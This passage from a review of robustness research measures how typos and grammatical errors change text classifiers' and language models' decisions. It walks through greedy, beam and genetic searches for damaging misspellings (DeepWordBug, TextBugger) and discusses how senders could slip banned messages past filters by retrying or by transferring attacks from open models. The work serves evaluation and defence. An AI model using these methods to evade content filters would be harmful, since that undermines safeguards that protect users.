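Zhao and colleagues used MulTypo to test 18 open models from the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and OLMo 2 families, all with at most 13 billion parameters. One of the five tasks, XNLI, was classification in the usual sense. The model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The Qwen models' average score hardly changed with errors in 10% of the words, and the OLMo models lost less than 10 points even with errors in 70%.

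The same models did worse on other tasks. At the 10% rate, Qwen's average on Belebele, a multiple-choice reading test, fell from over 50 to about 45. On arithmetic word problems, it fell from about 40 on clean text to about 27 at the 70% rate. A classifier needs only enough of the text to choose between a few categories, but a misread word in an arithmetic problem can make every later step wrong.

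The effect of typos varied widely by language. Averaged over tasks, typos in 10% of the words lowered Gemma's score by 11.9% in Russian, 10.6% in Bengali and 1.5% in German, while its English score rose by 2.0%. Zhao and colleagues conclude that models are most robust in languages that have plenty of training data and use the Latin script. Qwen fits this pattern less well. Its score fell most in Bengali (17.5%), but it fell more in English (5.6%) than in Russian (4.7%). The averages may not cover the same tasks in every language, so differences between tasks may explain some of these gaps.

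Larger Gemma models were more robust, with relative losses at the 10% rate of 9.9% for the smallest model, 5.7% for the middle one and 3.7% for the largest. Qwen showed no such trend, with losses of 5.7%, 8.2% and 5.7%. Further training to follow instructions raised scores on clean text, but neither it nor adding worked examples to the prompt made the models less sensitive to typos.

These losses are mostly much smaller than those of BERT and RoBERTa in the earlier tests, but the tasks and error generators also differ. Determining how much of the improvement comes from the models would require running old and new ones on the same corrupted texts.

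### Intent classifiers in Portuguese and English

Brom's 2026 preprint tests classifiers in a setting closer to everyday use. It compares Laya with Jev, a commercial model that, like Laya, receives its list of categories with each request. The models had to pick the user's intent from five options, given a request to a voice assistant such as "open temperature". Brom tested Laya both as released and after further training on 11,274 clean Portuguese requests, and used a separate version for English.

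The generator altered 5%, 10% or 20% of the words by replacing a letter with a keyboard neighbour, deleting a letter, doubling a letter or swapping two letters. Other conditions swapped adjacent words, removed punctuation and capital letters, or removed accents. A mixed condition combined several of these changes with typos. The last column of the table gives the share of trials in which a confidence threshold set on clean text missed its 95% accuracy target in the mixed condition.

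| System | Language | Clean accuracy | Typos in 10% of words | Mixed noise at 10% | Threshold failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | Portuguese | 95.0% | 93.9% | 93.9% | 15% |
| Jev | English | 96.1% | 94.7% | 94.8% | 75% |
| Laya, as released | Portuguese | 73.2% | 68.6% | 64.6% | 98% |
| Laya, as released | English | 81.6% | 75.2% | 74.4% | 18% |
| Laya, further trained | Portuguese | 97.3% | 94.4% | 93.9% | 100% |
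| Laya, further trained | English | 97.3% | 94.9% | 93.9% | 97% |

Jev lost 0.7 to 2.2 points across the conditions with typos or mixed noise, while the further-trained Laya lost 2.4 to 5.7 and the released Laya lost 4.6 to 9.6. Swapping adjacent words or removing punctuation changed almost nothing, so most of the loss appears to come from errors inside words. The further-trained Laya was 2.3 points more accurate than Jev on clean Portuguese text. Under noise, its lead was at most half a point, and Jev was 2.7 points ahead in the English condition with the most noise. A company that compared the two only on clean text could therefore choose the one that is less accurate on its customers' messages.

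Choosing among five options is probably easier than choosing among dozens of similar categories. Brom drew the four wrong options from all the other intents in the test data. When some wrong options came from the same area as the right answer, Jev's accuracy on clean Portuguese text fell by 4.2 points. On these harder items, two further-trained versions of Laya chose the right intent 44% and 37% of the time even when the request was empty, compared with 20% by chance, because they had learned which intents are common. Some of their correct answers on noisy text may also depend little on the text.

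### Acceptance thresholds set on clean text

Brom used clean requests with known answers to set the confidence threshold above which the software acts without human review. It chose the lowest threshold at which those requests gave a 95% Bayesian probability that accuracy on accepted requests was above 95%. Brom repeated this with 1,000 samples of clean requests and tested each threshold on other requests, both clean and noisy. On clean text, the thresholds for Jev and the further-trained Laya always met the target.

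The further-trained Laya shows why they then failed. Its accuracy on clean Portuguese requests was 97.3%, above the target even without a threshold, so the rule had almost nothing to filter out. In a related test on clean text, it accepted about 999 of every 1,000 requests. If the system accepts every message, accuracy among accepted messages is simply overall accuracy, and the errors per 1,000 messages are easy to count:

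- on clean text, 27 errors
- with typos in 10% of the words, 56 errors
- with mixed noise at 10%, 61 errors
- allowed by the 95% target, 50 errors

Typos alone are enough to break the target. The margin was 2.3 points, from 97.3% down to 95%, and the typos cost 2.9.

Jev and this Laya were both 93.9% accurate on Portuguese text with mixed noise, but Jev's thresholds failed in 15% of trials, compared with 100% for Laya's. This is probably because Jev was less accurate on clean Portuguese text. Its accuracy there was 95.0%, which left no margin above the target, so the rule had to set a stricter threshold. In the related clean test, Jev accepted about 975 of every 1,000 requests. If it rejects 25 of 1,000 noisy messages and gets 61 of the 1,000 wrong, it still meets the target as long as at least 13 of the wrong answers are among the 25 rejected. That is plausible, since wrong answers tend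 to have lower confidence. Failures rose to 75% in English, where Jev had more margin and therefore a looser threshold.

Brom also tried Learn then Test, a more cautious statistical method with a formal guarantee, but it failed in the same way because the guarantee depends on new messages resembling the ones used to set the threshold. Brom therefore recommends setting thresholds on text that contains the same noise as the messages the classifier will receive. The noise experiments were exploratory, although Brom registered the plan for them in advance.

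### Typos in messages from patients

Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, altered patients' messages to language models in nine ways that should not affect medical advice. They added typos or extra spaces, changed or removed the patient's gender, made the language more uncertain or more colourful, turned full stops into exclamation marks, and put everything in capital or lower-case letters. They used 61 cancer cases and 147 health questions from Reddit, and tested GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3 and a medical model. A program extracted yes-or-no decisions from the free-text answers, such as whether the patient should manage the problem at home or see a clinician.

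The typo generator inserted or replaced letters at 3% of the positions in the text. Volunteers in the keystroke study by Dhakal and colleagues got 3.1% of characters wrong before making corrections, so the generator's rate represents a patient who doesn't check the message. The models' answers vary even when the same message is entered twice, so Gourabathina and colleagues measured the change beyond that variation. The table gives this change in percentage points.

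| Effect on advice | Typos | Colourful language | Average of nine changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home care: advice changed | 7.0 | 12.9 | 7.3 |
| Home care: changed towards less care | 1.0 (not significant) | 6.5 | 4.6 |
| Home care: wrongly changed towards less care | 1.8 | 5.9 | 4.1 |
| Clinic visit: advice changed | 3.1 | 5.4 | 2.8 |
| Clinic visit: changed towards less care | 1.9 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
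| Clinic visit: wrongly changed towards less care | 1.1 (not significant) | 3.6 | 2.7 |

Typos made the advice about as unstable as the average alteration did, but had much less effect on its direction. Most of the extra changes in advice on home care seem to have been towards more care. The paper's broader finding that surface alterations lead models to recommend less care is therefore based mainly on the other alterations, and it would be misleading to quote it as a result about typos.

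In a separate test on 1,333 medical cases, typos lowered diagnostic accuracy by 6.5% to 7.5%, depending on whether the model received a case description or a conversation. All the other changes tested, including swapping the patient's gender and lowercasing the text, had broadly similar effects, so the cause is probably not specific to typing errors.

A change in a model's advice is a fault only if the alteration to the text should have made no difference. One way to check this is to compare models with clinicians. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) reports that when gender or writing style changed but the clinical content stayed the same, models changed their treatment recommendations more than clinicians did.

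### Why the losses differ so much

The table compares losses on classification tasks. For the results of Kumar and colleagues, it shows the share of five-letter words expected to contain at least one error, calculated from the character error rate by assuming that errors are independent.

| Test | Words altered | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues: SVM, news articles, 10 topics | 40% | 1.1 |
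| Kumar and colleagues: BERT, full film reviews | about 23% | 14 (F1) |
| Kumar and colleagues: BERT, single sentences | about 23% | 9 (F1) |
| Moradi and Samwald: RoBERTa, short questions | one per question | 12.3 to 16.8 |
| Brom: further-trained Laya, Portuguese requests | 10% | 2.9 |
| Brom: Jev, Portuguese requests | 10% | 1.1 |

The error rate doesn't determine the loss, since the highest rate in the table goes with one of the smallest losses. Comparisons within a single study are more informative because they hold more of the conditions constant. On Brom's Portuguese requests, with the same rate and kinds of typos, Jev lost 1.1 points, the further-trained Laya 2.9 and the released Laya 4.6, so the model matters. Zhao and colleagues tested the same models at the same typo rates on several tasks and found little damage in XNLI but a lot in arithmetic, so the task matters too.

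The effects of length and redundancy are harder to separate from those of the other factors. Repetition seems to have protected the long news articles in the table, but typing errors hurt classification of the long film reviews more than that of single sentences. A longer text helps only if it repeats the evidence for its category and the model can use the words that remain intact.

How a model processes words also affects how much typing errors lower its score. Moradi and Samwald tested ELMo, an older model that builds its representation of each word from the word's characters. ELMo scored 8.3 points below RoBERTa on clean questions, but 1.2 points above it after a random letter was inserted. After the other random letter errors, ELMo scored slightly below RoBERTa, but its score always fell less from its clean level. Common misspellings lowered ELMo's score by 22.9 points and RoBERTa's by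 32.6, which left ELMo 1.4 points ahead.

### What random insertion misses

Most generators apply the same error rate to every text, while real errors cluster in the writing of certain people. An SVM tested by Agarwal and colleagues scored 86.2% on clean articles, 85.1% when every article had errors in 40% of its words, and 39.3% when every word had an error. If instead 40% of the articles had an error in every word and the rest were clean, the overall error rate would still be 40%, but accuracy would be $0.6\times86.2+0.4\times39.3$, or about 67%. Real writers are not divided so sharply, but a test that spreads errors evenly can still seriously underestimate the harm.

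Generators also leave out many of the errors people make. A program that shifts letters around will rarely replace "their" with "there" or produce the wrong preposition, and it doesn't select errors to disguise an insult. A classifier that does well on random typos could still do badly on text from language learners or from users trying to get past a filter.

Random insertion is likely to miss a rare harmful typo, even if it is an ordinary one. If one in every 1,000 allowed versions of a message is misclassified, as in the earlier example, a test with ten random versions has about a 1% chance of including one. Almost every such test would therefore count the message as safe. The tester would need nearly 700 versions for an even chance of finding a misclassified one. But someone who kept resending the message with different misspellings would probably get it past the filter eventually.

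## Experiments that search for the most damaging typing errors

A person can look for misspellings that fool a classifier by resending a message with different ones. A program can search much faster because it can use the classifier's probabilities after each attempt to find which misspellings bring the decision closer to changing. Researchers use such programs to estimate worst-case error, whereas tests with random typos measure average error. This is partly why the programs' success rates are often many times higher than the accuracy losses from random typos. Another reason is that some altered texts no longer fit their original label.

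### How a greedy search works

Most searches for harmful typos are greedy, which means that they take the best step available at each point and never undo it. Suppose a classifier assigns "please cancel my order today" to the category "cancellation" with a probability of 0.98. The search usually begins by ranking the words by how much the decision depends on them. One common way is to delete each word in turn and measure

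$$I_i = p(x) - p(x_{-i}),$$

where $p(x)$ is the probability of the original decision and $p(x_{-i})$ is its probability once word $i$ is missing. If the probability falls to 0.35 without "cancel", to 0.90 without "order" and hardly at all without the other words, the search starts with "cancel". It tries the allowed misspellings, such as "cancle", "cacel" and "cancrl", and keeps the one that lowers the probability most. If the decision still hasn't changed, it goes on to "order". It stops when the decision changes or when it reaches its budget, which may limit the number of altered words or the number of calls to the classifier. The same procedure works with grammatical errors in place of typos.

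With 20 allowed misspellings per word, a five-word sentence has over four million versions, but a greedy search needs only 5 calls to the classifier to rank the words and at most 100 to try the misspellings.

A search that deletes words to find the important ones can miss a combination of errors that works. Deletion shows which words a decision depends on only if the evidence isn't repeated. Brom gives two Portuguese examples from the further-trained Laya. In a question about the time difference between California and New York, the word "horária" ("time") accounted for 0.995 of a probability of 0.997, so a search could start there. In a request for notifications about calendar events, deleting any single word left the decision unchanged because the remaining words were enough. Every word then looks unimportant, and the search may use up its allowed attempts on the wrong words.

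Beam search reduces this risk by keeping several of the most promising altered versions at each step instead of one. Genetic search keeps a population of altered versions, combines parts of the most damaging ones, adds random changes and repeats this over many generations. Both usually need more calls than a greedy search.

### DeepWordBug and TextBugger

DeepWordBug, published by Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues in 2018, was one of two early programs that set the pattern for later typo attacks. It needs only the classifier's output. One of its scores for ranking words compares the output for the text up to and including a word with the output for the text that ends just before it. The program then swaps, replaces, deletes or inserts letters in the top-ranked words, within a limit on total edits. These edits were meant to turn familiar words into ones missing from the model's vocabulary, which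 was easy when models used fixed lists of whole words.

TextBugger, published by Li, Ji and colleagues in 2019, also picks out the important words first, but it tries several kinds of edit on each and keeps the most harmful. The version used to build *Adversarial GLUE* could insert a space, delete a letter, swap two letters, or replace a letter with one from a neighbouring key or a similar-looking character. Changing "huge" to "hu ge" made three models wrongly accept a sentence as the answer to a question.

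Four of TextBugger's five edits imitate typing slips. The fifth disguises words with look-alike characters, producing strings like "fo01ish" that nobody types by accident. *Adversarial GLUE* counts all five as typos, so its figures for TextBugger mix ordinary typing errors with deliberate disguises.

### Corrupting the most influential words

A test can use the ranking step without the rest of the search. Desai and colleagues did this in a 2020 benchmark that compared errors placed at random with errors placed using LIME. For each text, LIME makes many copies (750 in this study) with random words removed, runs the classifier on them and fits a simple model that estimates each word's influence. The researchers then corrupted one, three, five or eight words, excluding common words such as "the". They tested FastText, a simple classifier that uses words and word pairs, and a bidirectional LSTM,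 a neural network that processes the words in order, both forwards and backwards.

Accuracy fell most on SST-2, the set of single-sentence film reviews. With eight corrupted words, the drop reached 11.1% for FastText and 37.9% for the LSTM, which had scored 89.5% on clean text and was left not far above chance on a two-category task. These are the largest drops from any corruption tested, including synonyms and other noise as well as spelling errors, so they are not estimates for typos alone. Few people would misspell eight words in one of these reviews, which average only 18 words.

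The effect of placement is clearer in a related experiment that deleted words instead of misspelling them. The table gives the LSTM's loss of accuracy in percentage points.

| Words deleted | Short reviews, random | Short reviews, guided by LIME | Long reviews, random | Long reviews, guided by LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8 | 12.5 | 0.6 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 7.6 | 19.4 | 0.6 | 6.1 |
| 5 | 9.5 | 19.4 | 1.1 | 8.1 |
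| 8 | 13.3 | 19.5 | 2.1 | 9.3 |

On short reviews, guided deletion has the largest advantage over random deletion when the program may delete only a few words. Once it deletes eight, random choice hits most of the important words anyway. The long reviews average 233 words, so eight random deletions affect only a small part of the text, and the advantage of guided deletion keeps growing. Worst-case and average-case tests therefore tend to differ most when errors are few relative to the length of the text, as they usually are in real writing.

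Deleting a word and misspelling it should have similar effects on a model with a fixed vocabulary of whole words, because the model has no entry for most misspellings. The effects can differ for a model that uses subword tokens, because it still receives fragments of the misspelled word, which may preserve some of the meaning or suggest a wrong one.

The placement of errors mattered much less for FastText. On the long reviews, random and guided deletions led to almost the same accuracy. On a set of encyclopedia entries, eight random deletions did slightly more harm than eight guided ones (89.2% accuracy against 90.1%). LIME's ranking is only an estimate, and it helps little if the evidence is spread evenly over many words. Guided corruption without a search therefore does not reliably measure the worst case.

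### Searching for one, two or three typos

Brom ran a full greedy search on 200 of the voice-assistant requests in each language. One typo changed 27.5% of the further-trained Laya's decisions on the Portuguese requests (95% confidence interval 21% to 34%), two changed 59% and three changed 77.5%. For Laya as released, the figures were 69%, 88% and 96%. Results in English were similar.

The errors look ordinary. Misspelling "open temperature" as "open temprature" changed the classifier's decision from a weather query to playing music. A Portuguese question about a cat groomer changed from small talk to playing a game when "existe" became "exiate". To avoid picking the most striking cases, Brom decided in advance to use the request with median confidence among those whose classification changed after one typo.

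The model's confidence was a poor guide to which decisions typos could change. Among the decisions that changed, the median probability before the change was 0.9999, and 88% of the Portuguese ones had started at 0.99 or higher. These high values are less surprising given that the further-trained Laya answered 896 of 1,000 clean requests with a confidence of at least 0.97. However, requests whose decisions changed after one, two or three typos overlapped across the whole range of confidence, so a threshold of 0.99 or even 0.9999 would not have separated fragile decisions from stable ones.

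The percentages are shares of all 200 requests. Brom does not mention excluding requests that the model already got wrong, so the percentages are not quite attack success rates. This makes little difference for the further-trained model. At 97.3% accuracy, it would have got about 5 of the 200 requests wrong without any typos, so its attack success rate for one typo is between roughly 26% and 28%. The released model got about 54 of the 200 wrong, so its 69% could correspond to an attack success rate anywhere from 58% to 95%.

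The figures for two and three typos probably also underestimate the worst case, because the search never withdraws its first typo, even if a different combination would have worked. It could in principle miss a successful single typo too. With five categories, for example, one typo might leave the original category's probability at 0.40 and the others at 0.15 each, so the decision stays the same. Another might leave the original at 0.45 but raise one rival to 0.55, which changes the decision. A search that ranks typos only by the original category's probability would select the first and miss the one that works.

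Brom did not attack Jev, the commercial model, so the experiment does not show whether Jev would hold up better. Jev lost less accuracy to random typos, but that is weak evidence about the worst case. Cost would not have prevented an attack, since 100 calls cost less than a fifth of a US cent at the price Brom paid for the random tests. Rounding might have made an attack harder, because Jev returns probabilities to two decimals and about three quarters of its answers put exactly 1.00 on one option. A greedy search gets no guidance from a typo that lowers the unrounded probability from 0.9999 to 0.996, because both round to 1.00. It would have to try typos blindly until one changed the rounded figure.

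### How a low failure rate and a high success rate can both be true

In the random test, typos in 10% of the words lowered the further-trained Laya's accuracy on Portuguese requests by only 2.9 points. A simple calculation shows why this is consistent with the 27.5% from the search.

Suppose that a text allows 50 different single typos and that each one changes the decision with probability 0.02. A random typo then succeeds 2% of the time. A search that tries all 50 succeeds if at least one of them works. If the typos are independent, the probability of this is

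$$1-0.98^{50}\approx 0.64.$$

The same classifier therefore fails 2% of the time in one test and 64% of the time in the other. This calculation assumes, only for illustration, that each typo succeeds or fails independently. In practice, typos in the same word tend to succeed or fail together, and some texts are more fragile than others.

Without that assumption, the random failure rate leaves the result of the search almost open. Let $h$ be the share of a text's $N$ possible typos that change the decision. A random typo succeeds with probability $h$, while an exhaustive search succeeds whenever $h$ is above zero, which means at least $1/N$. Averaged over all texts, the success rate $R_{\text{search}}$ must satisfy

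$$\bar h \le R_{\text{search}} \le \min(1, N\bar h),$$

where $\bar h$ is the average of $h$. With $N=50$ and $\bar h=0.02$, it can lie anywhere between 2% and 100%. The table shows four invented classifiers that a test with one random typo per text could not tell apart. The third column is the share of texts for which at least one of ten different random typos changes the decision.

| Where the harmful typos are | One random typo | Ten random typos, tried separately | Exhaustive search |
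|---|---|---|---|
| All 50 typos in 2% of texts, none elsewhere | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 20 of the 50 typos in 5% of texts, none elsewhere | 2% | 5% | 5% |
| Each typo harmful independently with probability 0.02 | 2% | 18% | 64% |
| Exactly one of the 50 typos in every text | 2% | 20% | 100% |

The typos that harm the further-trained Laya seem to be concentrated in certain requests. "Open temperature" allows roughly 100 single typos of the kinds in the test, counting a few neighbouring keys for each letter. If each typo independently had a 0.029 probability of changing the decision, a search would succeed on about 95% of such requests, but the actual search succeeded on 27.5%. The true probability for a typical typo is probably higher than 0.029, because that figure comes from a net accuracy loss of 2.9 points, which understates how many decisions change, and because a request of a few words gets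 about one typo or none at the test's typo rate. A higher probability would widen the gap between the actual search result and the one expected if typos acted independently.

Moradi and Samwald's test of RoBERTa hinted at similar clustering, since up to four random alterations did hardly more damage than one. If a quarter of the requests are fragile and the rest can survive almost any single typo, developers can guide repairs by looking for what the fragile ones have in common. This would not help if every text could be misclassified because of one particular typo.

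### Whether readers would keep the label

Some of the new decisions that Brom's search caused may be correct, because a typo can change what a request means. In Portuguese, dropping one letter turns "apagar a conta" (delete the account) into "pagar a conta" (pay the bill). The examples Brom prints remain readable, but apparently no one had people label all the altered requests.

*Adversarial GLUE* (2021) states in its abstract that around 90% of the examples produced by existing attacks either changed the meaning or misled human annotators. The paper's account of its filtering does not support so strong a reading, because the five annotators saw only examples that had passed two earlier filters. The first filter kept only examples that fooled all three models used (BERT, RoBERTa and a combination of several RoBERTa models). The second removed texts in which a word-level attack had altered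 more than 15% of the words.

The two automatic steps removed about 60% to 80% of the examples before anyone read them. An altered review that fools BERT but not RoBERTa still counts towards the 90%, even though it may be clear to readers and may expose a weakness in BERT.

The detailed filtering figures count the annotators' rejections separately. The two right-hand columns of the table give these rejections as a share of the examples shown to annotators. Annotators rejected an example when they disagreed with each other or chose a new label. TextFooler, included for comparison, replaces words with supposed synonyms.

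| Task | TextBugger's success rate | After all filters | Readers rejected, TextBugger | Readers rejected, TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) | 88.1% | 8.9% | 22% | 63% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI) | 69.4% | 8.9% | 35% | 78% |
| The same, smaller test set (RTE) | 85.9% | 10.0% | 26% | 57% |
| Whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI) | 82.5% | 5.9% | 54% | 75% |
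| Whether two questions mean the same (QQP) | 57.9% | 5.9% | 45% | 71% |

Readers accepted misspelled texts more often than texts with swapped words on every task. On film reviews, they agreed on a new label for only about 4% of the TextBugger examples, compared with 21% for TextFooler. If they had seen all of TextBugger's successes on these reviews and rejected 22%, its success rate would have fallen from 88% to about 69%, rather than to 9%. The true figure is probably somewhat lower, because readers never saw the most heavily altered texts.

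The other two main studies of validity concern word substitution. Morris and colleagues required closer synonyms and correct grammar, but neither requirement makes sense for a typo, which is a deliberate error that leaves the intended word recoverable. All nine attacks in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, by Dyrmishi and colleagues (2023), replaced whole words. It would be wrong to discount Brom's typo results by the amounts found in either study. The method of asking readers before counting a changed decision as a failure still applies to typos, especially where a single-letter error can produce another real word.

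On the typo examples in *Adversarial GLUE*, a large version of BERT scored 32.0%, RoBERTa 57.2% and the newer DeBERTa 74.9%, averaged over the tasks. Filtering had kept only examples that fooled models of the BERT and RoBERTa families, so the set is harder than ordinary misspelled text and the scores don't measure accuracy on such text. The filtering may also exaggerate DeBERTa's lead, because BERT and RoBERTa were tested on examples chosen because they fooled closely related models.

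### Which users a search represents

Critics can object that searching for the most damaging errors simulates an attacker, and few users resemble one. A customer reporting a late parcel doesn't see the classifier's probabilities, has no reason to mislead it and usually writes once. Placing errors at random simulates this customer better. Desai and colleagues justify random placement by saying that all words in a document should be equally likely to contain an error. That is only roughly true, since people mistype long words more often, but nobody accidentally mistypes a word because the classifier relies on it. Using a search to predict how many parcels the company will handle wrongly would therefore greatly overstate the number.

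Defenders of searching reply that rare failures turn up anyway, both through repeated attempts and through heavy traffic. These are separate arguments, and the one about repeated attempts is stronger.

Heavy traffic makes rare failures frequent. A service that receives a million messages with typos a day and mishandles 0.1% of them because of the typos makes 1,000 such mistakes daily. An average-case test with enough texts and realistic errors predicts that number directly. A search for the most damaging typos measures only the share of messages that some typo could have spoiled, but it gives developers concrete examples of failures to study and fix before users run into them.

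Repeated attempts raise a sender's chance of getting a banned message past a classifier. If each new misspelling has a 2% chance of getting through, the sender has an even chance of success after about 35 tries, so the 2% average over first attempts greatly understates the risk from this sender. Once other people copy a successful spelling, it is no longer rare, and the distribution of errors that the tester assumed has shifted towards the classifier's weak points. This reasoning assumes only that senders have a motive, some feedback and the chance to try again.

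Even a determined sender may be unable to search as effectively as the program does. Many filters only accept or reject a message, so the sender has no probabilities to guide a greedy search. The sender could instead search on a similar, openly available model and send the result to the real one. When *Adversarial GLUE* was built, 35% to 58% of TextBugger's successes, depending on the task, fooled all three models. Those models are closely related, so fewer would probably work against an unfamiliar commercial system. A success rate based on unlimited calls and exact probabilities is therefore an upper estimate of what most senders could achieve with the same kinds of error.

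When a classifier sorts customers' requests, users want it to succeed and a mistake causes a short delay, so the average-case error is the better guide, as the critics argue. Spam and abuse filters face senders who gain from failure and can try again. The defenders are right that the worst-case error is more useful there, provided that the search has roughly the same information and number of attempts as the senders.

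A classifier that picks out urgent messages from patients falls between these cases. Nobody is trying to fool it, so the expected number of missed messages depends on the average-case error. But one miss can be serious, and a search can find dangerous weaknesses with little effort before they affect a patient. The search's success rate does not measure the share of patients at risk.

Testers can also set the number of attempts to match the deployment, as in the column for ten random typos above. One attempt represents a customer who writes once, ten might represent someone who retries a blocked post a few times, and several hundred might represent a spammer with a script. Testers can do this without access to probabilities, using the same generator as in an average-case test. For the further-trained Laya, the result for one attempt would be close to the loss from random typos, and with enough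 attempts it would rise to at least the 27.5% that the search found with a single typo. A company would learn more about its own risk from how quickly the result rises between these two figures than from either figure alone.

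## Experiments with grammatical errors

A typing error often turns a word into a string that a model has rarely seen, while a grammatical error such as "the battery are terrible" combines familiar words in an unfamiliar way. When researchers insert grammatical errors at random, few of the model's decisions change, but they can still find a harmful error in many texts by searching for one. The most direct comparison of the two methods for grammar is by Yin and colleagues, who showed both results with the same eight types of error.

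### How to simulate a learner's errors

Yin and colleagues started with clean test sentences and inserted errors that are common in NUCLE, the corpus of marked student essays. For each type of error, they built a confusion set, a list of words or forms that writers might use in place of one another.

| Error type | Possible replacements | How the program chooses at random |
|---|---|---|
| Article or determiner | "a", "an", "the" or nothing | By frequency in NUCLE |
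| Preposition | 29 words such as "in", "on" and "at", or nothing | By frequency in NUCLE |
| Linking word | 17 words such as "and", "but" and "because", or nothing | By frequency in NUCLE |
| Noun number | Singular or plural | Only one alternative |
| Subject-verb agreement | "Scratches" or "scratch" | Only one alternative |
| Verb form | Present, past, progressive or perfect | All equally likely |
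| Word choice | Ten synonyms | All equally likely |
| Word order | An adverb swapped with a neighbouring adjective, participle or modal verb | Swaps the two words |

For the types in the first three rows, the program uses the instructors' corrections. Let $n_{ij}$ be the number of times that students wrote $j$ where the correction has $i$. Scaled so that the weights for each word add up to 1, the weight for replacing $i$ with $j$ is

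$$w_{ij}=\frac{n_{ij}}{\sum_k n_{ik}}.$$

If students had left out a necessary "the" 60 times, replaced it with "a" 35 times and replaced it with "an" 5 times (invented counts), the program would delete "the" with probability 0.60, change it to "a" with probability 0.35 and change it to "an" with probability 0.05. The synonyms for word-choice errors come from WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning, rather than from the students' writing.

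In the random version of the test, a parser first works out the grammatical structure of a sentence, such as the review "The battery is terrible and the screen scratches easily". The program then draws an error type according to how common each type is in NUCLE. If it draws an article error, it picks one of the sentence's two articles, say the one before "screen", and draws a replacement using the weights. If the replacement is a deletion, the result is "The battery is terrible and screen scratches easily".

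In the searched version, the program lists every replacement that any confusion set allows. "Battery" can become "batteries", "is" can become "are" or "was", and "terrible" can become any of ten synonyms. A greedy search would probably start with "terrible", the word that most affects the decision. Yin and colleagues let the search change at most 15% of the words, which is one word in this nine-word review. If it uses that change on "terrible", it never tests whether "are" would have worked.

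### Random and searched errors compared

The table gives attack success rates. The task in MRPC, which is new here, is to decide whether two sentences from the news have the same meaning. Yin and colleagues did not run the slower genetic search on the two largest test sets.

| Task | BERT, random | BERT, greedy | BERT, genetic | RoBERTa, random | RoBERTa, greedy | RoBERTa, genetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
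| Sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) | 4.7% | 33.5% | 58.5% | 3.5% | 31.1% | 56.4% |
| Same meaning (MRPC) | 3.7% | 31.3% | 59.0% | 3.0% | 20.5% | 38.9% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI) | 6.6% | 28.8% | – | 5.7% | 20.7% | – |
| Whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI) | 2.3% | 25.4% | – | 1.9% | 19.8% | – |

On film reviews, the random errors altered 14.4% of the words, almost three in an average sentence, and changed 4.7% of BERT's correct decisions. The greedy search altered only about 8% of the words, one or two per sentence, but changed 33.5% of the correct decisions, about seven times as many.

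However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of placement, because the search also selects the type of error and the replacement word, without accounting for how often students make each error. A test of placement alone would need the same mix of errors in both versions.

The genetic search changed 58.5% of BERT's decisions on the same reviews, so the greedy search missed many cases where an allowed combination of errors could have changed the decision. The genetic search first tries 60 random alterations of each text, which may help it find harmful errors in words ranked near the bottom. On film reviews and MRPC, the greedy search's success rate underestimates the worst case by at least 18 points for both BERT and RoBERTa.

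RoBERTa, which was trained on about ten times as much text as BERT, did better throughout the table. But the attack success rates for each model cover only the texts it first classified correctly, so the two models were tested on slightly different texts. On texts that all the models had classified correctly, greedy search changed 22.1% of BERT's decisions and 14.4% of RoBERTa's on MRPC. On film reviews, the figures were 30.0% and 28.2%, a difference that may well be due to chance.

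Yin and colleagues also raised the limit on altered words from 15% to 45% on MNLI, although the search never altered more than about 20% of the words. Success rates rose almost linearly, to an average of about 70% across the four models tested. More alterations make a sentence more likely to lose its original meaning, so some of the successes at higher limits may not be mistakes by the classifier.

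### Synonyms that count as grammatical errors

Yin and colleagues compared the harm done by each type of error by counting how often the successful greedy searches used it. On film reviews, word choice accounted for 233 of the 464 errors that changed BERT's decisions, and subject-verb agreement for 83. For RoBERTa, the counts were 195 and 83 out of 452. Word choice and agreement also came first and second on MRPC and MNLI.

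These counts don't measure how harmful a single error of each type is. For word-choice errors, the search can replace most nouns, verbs and adjectives and has ten options for each, so it has many more chances to find an error that works. Agreement errors allow only one alternative for each present-tense verb, and noun-number errors allow only one for each noun. Nouns are far more common in reviews than present-tense verbs, yet the search used noun-number errors only 13 times against BERT. A wrong verb ending therefore seems to do more harm than a wrong noun ending, although both usually just add or remove an "s".

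Many of the word-choice errors are not grammatical errors. In one example, "lots of fun" in a film review becomes "lots of merriment", which is odd but grammatical. The phrase is still positive, so a classifier that changes its decision has failed, but not because of grammar. Other replacements damage the meaning. One model had to decide whether a sentence answers a question about a flower people seek on Midsummer's Eve. To fool it, the search changed "looking for the fern flower" to "seem at the fern flower", after which the sentence no longer clearly answers the question.

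Two members of the research team checked 100 altered reviews and 100 altered MNLI pairs. Each found that 88% of the reviews kept their original label. For the MNLI pairs, the average of their two figures was 87.5%, compared with about 92% agreement among people on the unaltered pairs. If 12% of the successful attacks on BERT with film reviews are invalid, the success rate of greedy search falls from 33.5% to about 29.5%. Independent judges might have rejected more of the altered texts. Even so, loss of meaning explains only a small part of the gap between random errors and errors chosen by search.

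The 33.5% success rate includes both grammatical errors and synonyms, and the experiment gives no separate rate for the kinds of error that NUCLE's instructors would have marked. Leaving out word choice would lower the rate, but by an unknown amount, because the search would use other errors instead.

### Error profiles for groups of writers

In *Understanding Model Robustness to User-generated Noisy Texts*, Náplava and colleagues (2021) paid more attention to who makes the errors. Their program, KaziText, uses texts that people have corrected to estimate a separate error profile for each group of writers. Each profile records how much the group's error rate varies between sentences and how often the group makes eight kinds of errors: missing accents, capitalization, spelling, word endings and beginnings, punctuation, spacing, word order, and replaced common words or phrases.

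KaziText corrupts a clean sentence by drawing an error rate for it and then drawing errors at that rate. Some sentences therefore stay nearly clean while others receive many errors, as in real essays. The published procedure treats each sentence separately, so it does not appear to reproduce how errors accumulate in one person's writing.

The rates that KaziText learned differ widely between groups.

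| Writers | Words with errors |
|---|---|
| English: native-speaking students | 4.7% |
| English: students in Singapore (NUCLE) | 6.6% |
| English: examination candidates | 11.5% |
| English: learners on a writing-practice site | 11.7% |
| Czech: native-speaking students | 5.8% |
| Czech: native speakers in web discussions | 15.6% |
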